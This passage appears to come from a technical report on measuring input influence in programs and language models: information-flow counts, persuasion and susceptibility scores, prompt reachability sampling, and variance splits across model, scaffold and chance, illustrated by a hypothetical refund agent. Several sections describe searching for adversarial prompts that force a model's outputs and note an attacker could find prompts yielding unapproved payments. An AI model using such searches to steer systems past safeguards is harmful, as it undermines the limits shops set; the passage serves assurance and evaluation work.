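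The user chooses ε and δ, and each estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. When it is, the error in bits is at most log₂(1 + ε). For example, an estimate within a factor of 1.2 is off by at most about 0.26 bits, which is negligible for most purposes.

### Equal counts and unequal danger

Lacombe and Bardin wanted to help developers decide which security bugs to fix first. In one of their examples, a program copies a message into 256 bytes of memory, and each of two bugs lets an attacker make it copy too much. With the first bug, the attacker can choose among 40 sizes just below 2⁶⁴ bytes, all of which crash the program. With the second, the attacker can choose any of the 40 sizes from 257 to 296 bytes, which is enough to overwrite neighboring data and perhaps take control of the program. The attacker's influence over the size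 is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits, for both bugs.

A bug with a larger count can even be less dangerous. One of the real bugs they studied let an attacker redirect a program to any of 2⁴⁸ addresses (48 bits). Another allowed almost 2⁶⁴ values (nearly 64 bits), but none of them worked, because a usable address had to begin with two zero bytes and the values came from text that couldn't contain zero bytes.

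The refund limit has the same problem. Suppose items cost up to 100 dollars and shipping up to 8. Version B can pay 10,000 different amounts without approval if it checks the limit after adding shipping, and 10,800 if it checks before. The fault breaks the property but adds only 0.11 bits of influence.

Lacombe and Bardin therefore compute the set of reachable values instead of only its size. Their algorithm, Shrink and Split, finds the smallest and largest reachable values and asks a solver whether every value in between is also reachable. If not, the solver returns one that isn't, and the algorithm splits the range there and repeats the process on each part. An expert can then give each value a weight w(v) for how dangerous it is, and score the bug by

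(sum of w(v) over reachable values) ÷ (sum of w(v) over all values)

With weights that favor small overflows, the bug that only crashes the program scores about 0 and the other scores 0.084.

Shrink and Split gave a more precise set than Newsome's algorithm in 135 of the 251 cases and a less precise one in 11. It finished all the cases in 11 minutes, while Newsome's algorithm took over two hours and timed out on one. Two exact projected counters timed out on five and six cases respectively, and an approximate counter timed out on one.

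The weighted score matched the researchers' manual ratings on all 15 bugs, 13 of them from real software, while the bare count matched on only seven. The same researchers chose the weights and made the ratings, so this comparison is not very independent. Better evidence is that the analysis exposed a mistake in an earlier human assessment, which had missed security checks that made one bug much less useful to attackers.

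The method follows one path through the program at a time, so it can miss values reachable only by another path. This matters more for assurance than for ranking known bugs, because assurance requires an engineer to know that no path leads to a bad value.

An engineer could also measure the inputs' influence on a single yes/no output, whether a run broke the 100-dollar rule. With a working guard in front of the bank, the answer is always no, so the influence is 0 bits. Without a guard, it is 1 bit if some inputs break the rule and others don't. This measure separates the two systems, unlike the 16,600 bits in version C's system prompt. But showing that no input can break the rule means proving the property, so the measure can't predict how much work the proof will take. The measure would also be 0 bits for a program that broke the rule on every run.

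### What inputs could determine and what they usually do

Influence ignores how often each output occurs. Suppose a refund program contains a forgotten six-digit maintenance code. If a customer enters it, the program pays any whole number of dollars the customer asks for, up to 1,023. Otherwise it pays nothing. There are 1,024 possible payments, including zero, so the influence is 10 bits, even though almost nobody will ever enter the code.

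Mutual information takes this into account. It measures how much the inputs X determine the output Y under a given distribution of inputs:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the Shannon entropy of the output Y, the sum of −p(y) log₂ p(y) over all outputs, where p(y) is the probability of output y. (This differs from the growth rate that Asarin and colleagues call entropy.) H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the output that remains once the input X is known. For a deterministic program it is 0, because the input determines the output.

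In the maintenance-code example, the mutual information is about 0.00003 bits if customers pick codes and amounts at random, but almost 10 bits if they all know the code and use it. The channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce. For a deterministic program, it is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, as Phan notes in a summary of earlier work, so it equals the influence.

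The right measure depends on who supplies the inputs. For programs that leak secrets, Blackwell, Becker and Clark (2025) recommend in *NIFuzz* using channel capacity when an attacker understands the program and controls its inputs. For an attacker who doesn't understand the program, or can only watch, they recommend conditional mutual information, which holds the public inputs fixed. In one of their examples, a program returns the remainder of a secret number divided by 4 if a public number is a multiple of 4, and otherwise returns the public number's own remainder. The secret can determine up to 2 bits of the output. If all numbers are equally likely, it does so a quarter of the time, so the conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits.

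Mutual information takes more work to compute than channel capacity. Channel capacity needs only one projected count, but mutual information also requires the number of inputs that lead to each output, so a program with n output bits can need up to 2ⁿ separate counts. *Scalable Precise Computation of Shannon Entropy* (Lai, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents an exact tool that avoids listing every output by splitting the formula into independent parts and reusing earlier counts. The tool solved 332 of 459 test problems, compared with 276 for the best earlier estimator.

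Testing can handle larger programs, but it gives weaker results. Blackwell and colleagues ran their tool on programs of up to 278,000 lines. Confirming 30 bits by collecting different outputs would take more than a billion outputs, so for large leaks the tool flips individual input bits and records which output bits change. Collecting outputs gives only a lower bound on the channel capacity, meaning the inputs have at least that much influence, but an engineer who wants to rule out bad behavior usually needs an upper bound.

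When a system makes random draws, as version C does, counting its possible outputs no longer measures how far its inputs determine them. For example, a program that ignores its inputs and pays one of 1,024 amounts at random has 10 bits' worth of possible outputs, but the mutual information between its inputs and outputs is 0.

### How far context shifts a language model's answer

A language model usually gives every possible next token some probability, so almost any text could follow any prompt. It is therefore more useful to measure how much a prompt changes those probabilities. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) define two scores for this in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. They ask a model a fixed question q, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", and put different texts, called contexts, in front of it.

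The persuasion score of a context c measures how far it moves the probabilities of the answers a:

ψ(c) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Here p(a | q) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the contexts. A score of 0 means the context makes no difference compared with that average. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c)

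This equals the mutual information between the context and the answer. It is 0 if the context has no effect and reaches its maximum, the entropy of the answer, if the context fully determines the answer. Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose a shop asks version C's model whether to refund a vase, yes or no. If the customer writes that the vase arrived broken, the model answers yes with probability 0.9. If the customer writes "I changed my mind", the probability is 0.1. When the two messages are equally common, each has a persuasion score of 0.53 bits, so the susceptibility is also 0.53 bits. If only one customer in 100 reports a broken vase, that message's persuasion score rises to 2.4 bits, because the model's response to it is now further from the average response. But the susceptibility, which averages the scores over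 all messages, falls to 0.025 bits. As with the maintenance code, an average can hide a rare input that has a large effect.

Du and colleagues tested the scores on six Pythia models, which are open and have 70 million to 12 billion weights. These models are small and old by today's standards. The questions covered 122 relations, such as a country's official language. For each relation, they used 50 real people, places or other things, 50 invented by another model, and 600 contexts.

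They expected contexts to have less effect when a question was about something in the model's training data. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the real names were significantly less susceptible than the invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations for open questions, and in 61 for yes/no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for names that appeared more often with their correct answer in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

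The persuasion score was only a partial guide to whether a context changed the model's answer. In 59 percent of relations for open questions and 34 percent for yes/no questions, contexts that changed the answer to the one they suggested scored significantly higher than those that left it unchanged. Part of the reason may be that a context can score as high for making the model more confident in its original answer as for changing that answer.

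### Persuasion toward a chosen answer

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, add a direction with the targeted persuasion score. The researcher picks a target, and the score is

(distance to the target without the context) − (distance to the target with it)

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one probability distribution over answers into another, where each move counts as the probability moved times the distance between the two answers. In the basic version, every wrong answer is equally far from the target, so the score is the rise in the target's probability. If a message raises the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.9, it scores 0.8. A score of −1 means the context moved the model from certainty about the target to certainty about something else.

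Another version gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose a model rates the damage to a vase from 0 to 9, and the target is 9. A photograph that moves the rating from 3 to 7 scores 6/9 − 2/9, or about 0.44. The basic version would give 0, because the probability of a 9 hasn't changed.

Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5 models to rate films after reading nine positive reviews and one negative one. The negative review had more effect at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. This pattern appeared in the targeted score but not in the models' most likely ratings. An engineer who checks only the answer a model gives could therefore miss an input that nearly changes that answer.

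They also asked a model to place sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right. Adding detailed expert definitions to the prompt moved the model's ratings closer to the experts' by an average of only 0.011 on social issues and 0.016 on economic ones. Adding five worked examples moved the ratings closer to the experts' on social issues (0.062) but further away on economic issues (−0.072). The wording of a long addition to a prompt can involve many bits of choice and still have little effect on the answers.

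### What the scores would mean for version C

To use these scores, the shop could ask version C's model a fixed question about an order, such as "Should this refund be paid, yes or no?", and vary one kind of text while keeping the rest the same. The susceptibility can't exceed 1 bit, however many bits the system prompt leaves undecided, because a yes/no answer has at most 1 bit of entropy.

A low score can be bad. The shop wants its system prompt to strongly affect the answer, and it wants the model to respond to a report that a vase arrived broken, but not to give in just because a customer insists. The shop would have to score these kinds of text separately and decide how much effect each should have.

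The scores also depend on which contexts the researchers sample, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. The number of messages the shop needs to test depends largely on how rare the harmful ones are, and an average score doesn't measure that.

Both groups measured only next-token probabilities, because estimating those of whole answers takes far more computing. If "100 dollars" and "103 dollars" begin with the same token, the difference between them doesn't affect such a score. The targeted score can in principle handle longer answers, but only if someone can list the possible answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sorting free text into a limited number of groups by meaning, but someone would still have to define the groups.

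An agent also does more than answer one question. Version C might approve a customer's request for a 60-dollar refund, then approve it again when the customer repeats the request. Each approval could seem sensible on its own, so scoring the answers separately would not reveal that Version C had refunded the same item twice.

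## Estimating which outputs prompts can reach

Two approvals can each look sensible but together be a mistake, so an engineer needs a measure that covers a whole conversation. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with inputs, provides one. Researchers began applying control theory to language models in 2023. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, including ways to steer a model through its prompts, weights and internal signals. The research on prompts matters most for version C, because shops and customers can change what the model reads but not its weights.

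### States, inputs and readouts

The state of a system is whatever its next move depends on. For version C, the state is the text the model works from, which starts with the system prompt and any notes from memory and grows with every message. A control input is anything a person can choose in order to influence the system, such as a customer's message. The readout is the feature of the system's behavior that the engineer decides to measure.

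The reachable set contains every value of the readout that some series of inputs can bring about from a given starting state. In symbols,

R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U lead to yₜ = y}

where x₀ is the starting state, U is the set of possible inputs and yₜ is the readout after t turns.

Suppose a customer has bought a 120-dollar item, and the readout is the total that version C has refunded on it so far. After one message the total might be 0 or 60 dollars, depending on what the customer wrote. After two messages it might be 0, 60 or 120, so the reachable set has grown from two values to three and now includes the full refund that worries the shop. If the system makes no random draws, the messages' influence on the readout is the base-2 logarithm of the set's size, which after two messages is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

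A system is controllable on a set of outputs if people can reach all of them from every starting state. For example, a note in memory about an earlier refund might stop version C from paying again. Then 120 dollars is reachable from some starting states but not others, so the system isn't controllable on any set of outputs that includes it.

An output can be reachable and still very unlikely. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued from idealized assumptions about training that a chatbot can reach any meaning, which they define as a class of sentences that count as equivalent, "albeit with small probability". They also argued that within the space of meaningful sentences, a suitable prompt can make the outcome almost certain. This implies that a skilled adversary could steer a chatbot anywhere. But they added that its designers can set up the random draws to keep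 it away from undesirable states.

### Short prompts and single tokens

The first large experiment used short prompts and one-token outputs. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and put up to ten tokens in front of each. A program searched for added tokens that would make a particular target the model's most likely next token. They tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which have 7 or 40 billion weights.

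| Target | Share reached with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | Over 97% on all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | Over 85% on all three models |
| Any token in the vocabulary, with equal chances | 46% on Falcon-7b |

Adding four or fewer tokens to the prompt made some of a model's least likely next tokens its most likely choice. Among the targets the search reached, the number of added tokens hardly depended on the target's initial probability. An output's low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that no prompt can produce it.

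Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so the 46 percent that ten prompt tokens can reach is about 30,400 tokens, or 14.9 bits out of a possible 16.

A successful search proves that the target is reachable, but a better search might succeed where this one fails, so the results give only a lower bound on the reachable set. Bhargava and colleagues proved an upper bound for a single self-attention layer, the component of a language model that passes information between tokens. If the layer's output without the added tokens is too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it, and the distance that a prompt can correct grows in proportion to k. Extending the proof to a full model, which stacks many such layers with other components in between, remains an open problem.

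These models are now several generations old. The experiment also tested only one token of output, and Bhargava and colleagues left conversations, tools and longer answers to later work.

### One network, every computable function

Longer prompts and room for intermediate steps may remove any limit on what a model can compute. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that one fixed transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt. Each function needs only one prompt, which works for all of its inputs.

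The proof treats the prompt as a program. Qiu and colleagues write the function as a list of simple instructions for an imaginary machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction moves the machine along a tape, writes a digit, or jumps to another instruction depending on the current digit. The network runs the program by writing down each step in working text before the answer, and it looks back through that text to retrieve what a tape currently contains. The scheme needs only 23 different tokens. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, a standard theoretical computer, takes at most on the order of t log t steps of working text.

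This makes a raw count of possible behaviors useless for comparing systems. There are infinitely many computable functions, so the count is infinite for any product built on such a network, with or without a guard in front of the bank, and even for an ordinary laptop. Rice's theorem also applies to prompts as it does to programs, so no procedure can check every prompt for forbidden outputs.

Limiting reply length makes the count of possible replies finite but no more useful. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 1,661 bits of possible variation, whether the model is excellent or untrained.

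The proof doesn't show that any trained model has this ability. Qiu and colleagues chose the network's weights by hand, and training might never produce such weights. They also simplified how the network weighs earlier tokens, and allowed it unlimited working text and exact arithmetic, or at least precision that grows with the length of the computation.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, came closer to a real product. They wrote 2,027 rules that simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Each rule reads two symbols at the front of a queue and adds one or two symbols at the back. Given a single system prompt and set to always pick the most likely token, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly.

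A trained model can therefore act as a general-purpose computer, at least when special software feeds it the queue two symbols at a time. But experts designed the prompt for this purpose, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary customer's message would lead version C to approve a bad refund.

### Sampling conversations

A more practical approach is to sort outputs into a small number of classes and estimate which classes turn up. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, turned this into a method and a free software toolkit, which Apple released. It works like this:

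1. Choose a readout and divide its values into N classes, such as safe and unsafe.
2. Choose a starting state and a probability distribution over prompts.
3. Choose a threshold p, below which a class is too rare to count, and an acceptable chance δ of missing a class that does count.
4. Run m conversations with randomly drawn prompts, and record every class that appears.

The number of conversations has to satisfy

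m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

If a class has a probability of at least p, one conversation misses it with a probability of at most 1 − p, and m independent conversations all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N classes, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term of the formula.

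For two classes, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the second term is log(0.025) / log(0.999), or just over 3,687. The engineer therefore needs 3,688 conversations. Other choices, all with δ = 0.05, give these numbers:

| Classes | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 3,688 | 36,887 |
| 10 | 104 | 5,296 | 52,981 |
| 100 | 149 | 7,598 | 76,006 |

The number of conversations needed depends far more on the threshold p than on the number of classes. Making p ten times smaller takes about ten times as many conversations, while going from two classes to 100 only about doubles the conversations needed.

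The formula holds for any system, so it has to allow for the worst case. In a check on the open model Gemma3-4B, the formula required 104 samples, but Cheng and colleagues found that about 40 were enough.

Suppose the shop runs 3,688 conversations with version C and none ends in an unapproved payment above 100 dollars. Either such payments happen in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or the sample was unlucky, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. With 10,000 customers a day, a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean nearly ten violations a day. If one sampled conversation ends in such a payment, the payment is reachable.

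The formula has no term for the size of the model, the number of possible prompts or the length of the conversation. Version A would need the same 3,688 runs as version C to support the same claim by this method, even though version C leaves far more undecided and version A can be checked faster by reading its rule.

### Outputs within reach from almost anywhere

Cheng and colleagues also estimate a controllable set, which contains the classes that prompts can reach from nearly all starting states. The user picks a tolerance α, and a class belongs to the set if prompts can reach it from at least a share 1 − α of starting states, ignoring classes rarer than p. In their example, three of four opening texts can lead to a sentence of a given length, so that length belongs to the controllable set when α = 0.25.

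To estimate the set, the toolkit samples k starting states, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the classes that all of them share. The number of starting states must be at least

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ_C is the chance of exceeding that limit. Errors in the separate reachable sets accumulate, so each set needs more samples than it would alone. With ten classes and p = 0.05, one reachable set takes 104 conversations. For the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues used 61 starting states and 204 conversations for each, or 12,444 in total.

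### Formality, word length and pictures

In the main experiment, three models with three or four billion weights each wrote a story at a requested level of formality, from 0 to 1. A separate model scored each story's formality. If the score was off target, an automatic message gave the score and prompted another attempt, for up to five turns.

Cheng and colleagues found that with no examples in the prompt, none of the three models could reach every level of formality by the fifth turn, and all leaned toward formal writing. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57 percent of it.

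A model that can reach the whole range may still miss the value a user asks for. Given examples, Qwen3-4B was the most accurate of the three models, with a typical error of 0.09, but it tended to overshoot. In one conversation, the request was for 96 percent formality. The first attempt scored 99.7 percent, and after three corrections the score was still above 99.6 percent.

A model's results on one task poorly predicted its results on another. Qwen3-4B covered all levels of formality but only 7 percent of the range of average word lengths, while Gemma3-4B covered 61 percent of that range. A controllability score therefore applies only to a model with a particular readout and way of prompting.

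Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage of the formality range rose steadily with size, and tests of text length and word length showed a similar trend. Accuracy also improved with size, most among the smallest models, and then leveled off. Without examples, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

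Image generators had similar problems. Cheng and colleagues asked four of them for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind. The best, FLUX-s, had a typical error of 3.5 objects. When the prompt specified a position, such as the top left, the models still tended to put the object in the center. Two of the models could produce every level of color saturation, but the level they produced was almost uncorrelated with the level requested (a correlation below 0.1).

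The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* reports that the study included no frontier models. The study's method treats the model as a black box, so evaluators could apply it to the systems of late 2026, but the scores for these small models may not carry over to those systems.

### Rare outcomes and unsampled prompts

The method can miss any class with a probability below p. The experiments used p = 0.05, so they might have missed an outcome that occurs in one conversation out of 25. This hardly matters for a story's formality, but it would be unacceptable for payments, where the shop would have to choose a much smaller p and run more conversations.

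A more serious limitation is that p refers to the prompts the engineer sampled. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't transfer to other prompts, starting states or readouts. A Falcon model has 2¹⁶⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and Bhargava and colleagues searched and found effective ones that random sampling would almost certainly have missed. An attacker can search too, so if a sample of ordinary customers' messages causes no unapproved payments, that is weak evidence about what an attacker's messages would do. Searching and sampling complement each other, but neither can show that no prompt leads to an unapproved payment.

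Openness adds to the work here, although it doesn't appear in the formula. An engineer can test version A with prices and dates from the shop's sales records, but to test version C, someone has to produce realistic messages in every style and language that customers use, along with realistic notes in memory. The shop's system prompt is also part of the starting state, so the guarantee no longer holds once the shop rewrites that prompt. If a vendor supplies version C to 20 shops and each writes its own prompt, testing them all to the same standard takes 73,760 conversations.

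The controllable set doesn't solve this problem, because it includes only outputs that can be reached from nearly all starting states. Suppose an unapproved payment is reachable under 17 of the 20 system prompts, or 85 percent. With α = 0.1, the controllable set excludes the payment because the threshold is 90 percent. For safety, the engineer needs to know whether any of the 20 prompts allows the payment, so they need the union of the reachable sets.

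More detailed readouts also require more conversations. Five separate scores with ten levels each have 100,000 combinations. If these were all equally likely, p could be no higher than 0.00001, and covering them would take about 1.45 million conversations. Real scores often move together, which reduces the number of combinations that occur. If there are still too many, Cheng and colleagues suggest merging them into two groups, safe and unsafe. This still requires a reliable way to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones.

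### When a high score is bad news

Users generally want a model whose prompts can reach many outputs. A shop that asks version C for a warmer tone, shorter replies or answers in Spanish expects to get them. But this responsiveness makes a system harder to assure, because the engineer can't rule out that some prompt will produce an unwanted output.

Full coverage is therefore good for some readouts and bad for others. The shop wants full coverage for formality. For a readout with the two classes safe and unsafe, full coverage means that some prompts lead to unsafe behavior, so the shop would much prefer a score of one half. But a system that is always unsafe also scores one half, so the engineer has to look at which outputs are in the set.

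The experiments covered only harmless attributes, so whether the trend with size applies to harmful outputs remains open. Larger models followed requests about style more fully, and they might follow harmful requests more fully too. But they might also be better at recognizing and refusing them.

A working guard keeps unapproved payments above 100 dollars out of the reachable set no matter what the prompt is, so the shop can have both a responsive model and a reliable limit on payments.

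## Dividing differences in behavior among model, prompt, scaffold and chance

A reachable set contains the outputs that can occur, but it doesn't show which part of the system makes them differ. Suppose version C pays a second 60-dollar refund in some test conversations and refuses it in others. The cause could be the model, the wording of the system prompt, the scaffold or the random draws, and an engineer would handle each differently. Several research groups have run many combinations of parts to try to measure how much each one contributes to the differences in the results.

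### Splitting a small table

Variance measures how far scores spread around their average. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and when every model runs in every scaffold, it splits into parts that add up to the whole. Suppose two models each run in two scaffolds, and the score is the share of refund requests handled correctly:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
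| Model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The squared distances of the four scores from 0.55 add up to 0.19. Each model's average is 0.15 away from 0.55, so the models account for 4 × 0.15² = 0.09 of this. The scaffolds' averages are the same distance away, so they also account for 0.09. The remaining 0.01 is the interaction, which depends on the particular combination of model and scaffold. If the two effects just added up, model A in scaffold 1 would score 0.55 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.85, not 0.8.

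Dividing by 0.19 gives the variance shares: 47 percent for the model, 47 percent for the scaffold and 5 percent for the interaction.

Now suppose the developers of scaffold 2 make it more like scaffold 1. The models stay the same, but the shares change a great deal:

| Scores of A and B in scaffold 2 | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.7 and 0.4 (half the gap closed) | 71% | 26% | 3% |
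| 0.75 and 0.5 (three quarters closed) | 89% | 10% | 1% |

A variance share therefore depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose to compare, so it isn't a property of any one system.

### Signal, noise and the choice of what to compare

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological measurement, uses these variances to work out how far to trust a comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI agents. The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, meaning the things the scores are supposed to distinguish. Differences between those things count as signal, and any variation that could change their order counts as noise. Reliability is signal divided by signal plus noise, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

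If the object is the model, the formula is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(n × s)]

where V stands for variance, n is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V(model × scaffold) is large when some models suit some scaffolds much better than others. V(rest) covers chance and everything else that the analyst can't separate. The difficulty of a task drops out, because a task that is equally hard for every model doesn't change their order.

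Suppose the four variances are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.3, in the order of the formula. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.77. Doubling the tasks to 100 raises it only to 0.78, and adding more can't raise it above 0.80, because the scaffold term doesn't shrink. Doubling the scaffolds to four instead raises it to 0.86.

The shop will deploy one model in one scaffold, so its object of measurement is the pair. Any advantage from a good match between the two carries over to deployment, so V(model × scaffold) counts here as signal instead of noise.

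Hardy and colleagues analyzed 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and found that complete systems could be ranked much more reliably than the underlying models. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most about 0.10.

They also estimated how similarly the same models rank on the same tasks under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. The low figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

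Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84 percent probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model, so two scaffolds with the same average can fail on different tasks. All these figures concern rankings, and the scores themselves were substantially less reliable on every benchmark. This matters for assurance because a shop needs a score to know how often version C misstates the returns policy.

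### Running the same agent again

Part of the noise is due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this part in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects that an agent has to fix. They ran three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

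The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Many published improvements are no bigger than that. The spread was no smaller at temperature 0, even though the software then always picks the most likely token. Rounding and the way computers split up the calculation can still change a token, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Temperature also affected the average score. In the same scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at 0, so an engineer who tests at a low temperature can't assume the results will hold at a higher one.

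Two measures show what chance does to individual tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b items from a. For a task solved in six of ten runs, pass@5 is 100 percent and pass^5 is 6/252, or about 2 percent.

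For DeepSWE-preview in its better scaffold, a single run solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average. At least one of five runs succeeded on 52.9 percent of tasks, and all five succeeded on 15.5 percent, so five runs would give mixed results on about 37 percent. If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of being solved, all five runs would succeed on only about 0.5 percent of tasks. Much of the variation therefore lies between tasks the agent nearly always solves and tasks it almost never solves.

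For the refund assistant, pass^k is the right measure of good service, because the shop wants version C to apply the policy every time. For a forbidden payment, the relevant number is the chance that it happens at least once, because a customer who is refused can ask again.

The three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest of them was also the most consistent. But chance was a large factor with newer models too.

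### Five settings varied together

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied five settings of a research agent:

- the information it received beyond the task description, from none to a full recipe (four levels)
- whether it wrote out its reasoning and kept it for later steps (three levels)
- how strongly the prompt told it to check its own answer (four levels)
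- the time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the size of the model (three Qwen3.5 models)

They tested all 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. This design, called full factorial, reveals interactions that changing one setting at a time would miss. They ran each combination five times on each of four tasks from astrophysics and genomics, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. On three of the tasks, the agent could do well only by finding a specialist model and working out how to use it. Including follow-up experiments, they recorded 18,240 runs.

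In 42 percent of combination-task pairs, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, 46.1 percent of the variance in scores came from differences between combinations, and the other 53.9 percent came from rerunning the same combination.

Information had the largest effect on all three tasks that needed a specialist model. Going from its worst level to its best moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between reruns. The equivalent figure was 0.2 to 1.3 for model size and about 0.1 for the instruction to check the answer.

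The settings also interacted. More time raised the average score of the largest model but lowered that of the two smaller ones, perhaps because they spent the extra time on an approach that wasn't working and then submitted a poor answer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the order of importance changed, and the time limit mattered more than the information.

The agent compared its answer with reference data in 19 percent of runs with no checking instruction and in only 22 percent with the strictest one. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave the agent a tool that scored its answer, that share roughly tripled regardless of the prompt. A shop that wants version C to check its refund decisions would therefore probably do better to build a checking tool into the scaffold than to add a sentence to the system prompt.

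### Models that meet only one scaffold

Few groups can afford a full factorial design, so others use public leaderboards, where teams submit whatever combinations they like. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed two of them with an item response model, a method that educational testers use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. It assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

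where p is the probability that an agent solves a task, and the pair effect covers whatever the model and scaffold don't explain separately. The shares below divide up the first three terms and leave task difficulty out.

| Leaderboard | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, where models and scaffolds cross | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
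| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds cross | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first two rows differ mostly because of study design. On the full SWE-bench leaderboard, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, no statistical method can separate their effects from the results alone, and the split depends largely on the method's assumptions. Bulut therefore repeatedly removed runs until every remaining model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every remaining scaffold with at least two models, which left ten of each. With so few, the uncertainty ranges are wide, at 54 to 93 percent for the model and 2 to 39 percent for the scaffold.

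The 35 remaining runs also vary more in ability, with about twice the total variance of all 166 runs. Nearly all of the increase is between models. As in the small table, the scaffold's share of the variance can fall because the models differ more, even if the scaffolds matter as much as before.

The pair effect was small but real on both leaderboards. EPAM's scaffold, for example, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result (53 percent) and GPT-4o one of its worst (26 percent, against 38 or 39 percent in two other scaffolds). Some of the effect comes from chance and from differences that the labels don't record, such as a newer version of a scaffold, rather than from interaction. Bulut found and dropped two files with faulty results, which would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

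Low-order effects are enough to predict averages, as they were in tests of combined changes to a model's input. Bulut predicted the score of each new model-scaffold pairing from runs of the same model with other scaffolds and the same scaffold with other models. The average error was 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Such predictions are useful for choosing a model, but far too coarse to support a claim that failures are rare.

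These results are consistent with the low agreement that Hardy and colleagues found on some benchmarks. The SWE-bench runs go back to October 2023, and models released up to three years apart differ so much that changing the scaffold seldom reverses their order. When models are similar in strength, a small shift can reverse it.

### A prompt's share depends on how much of it changes

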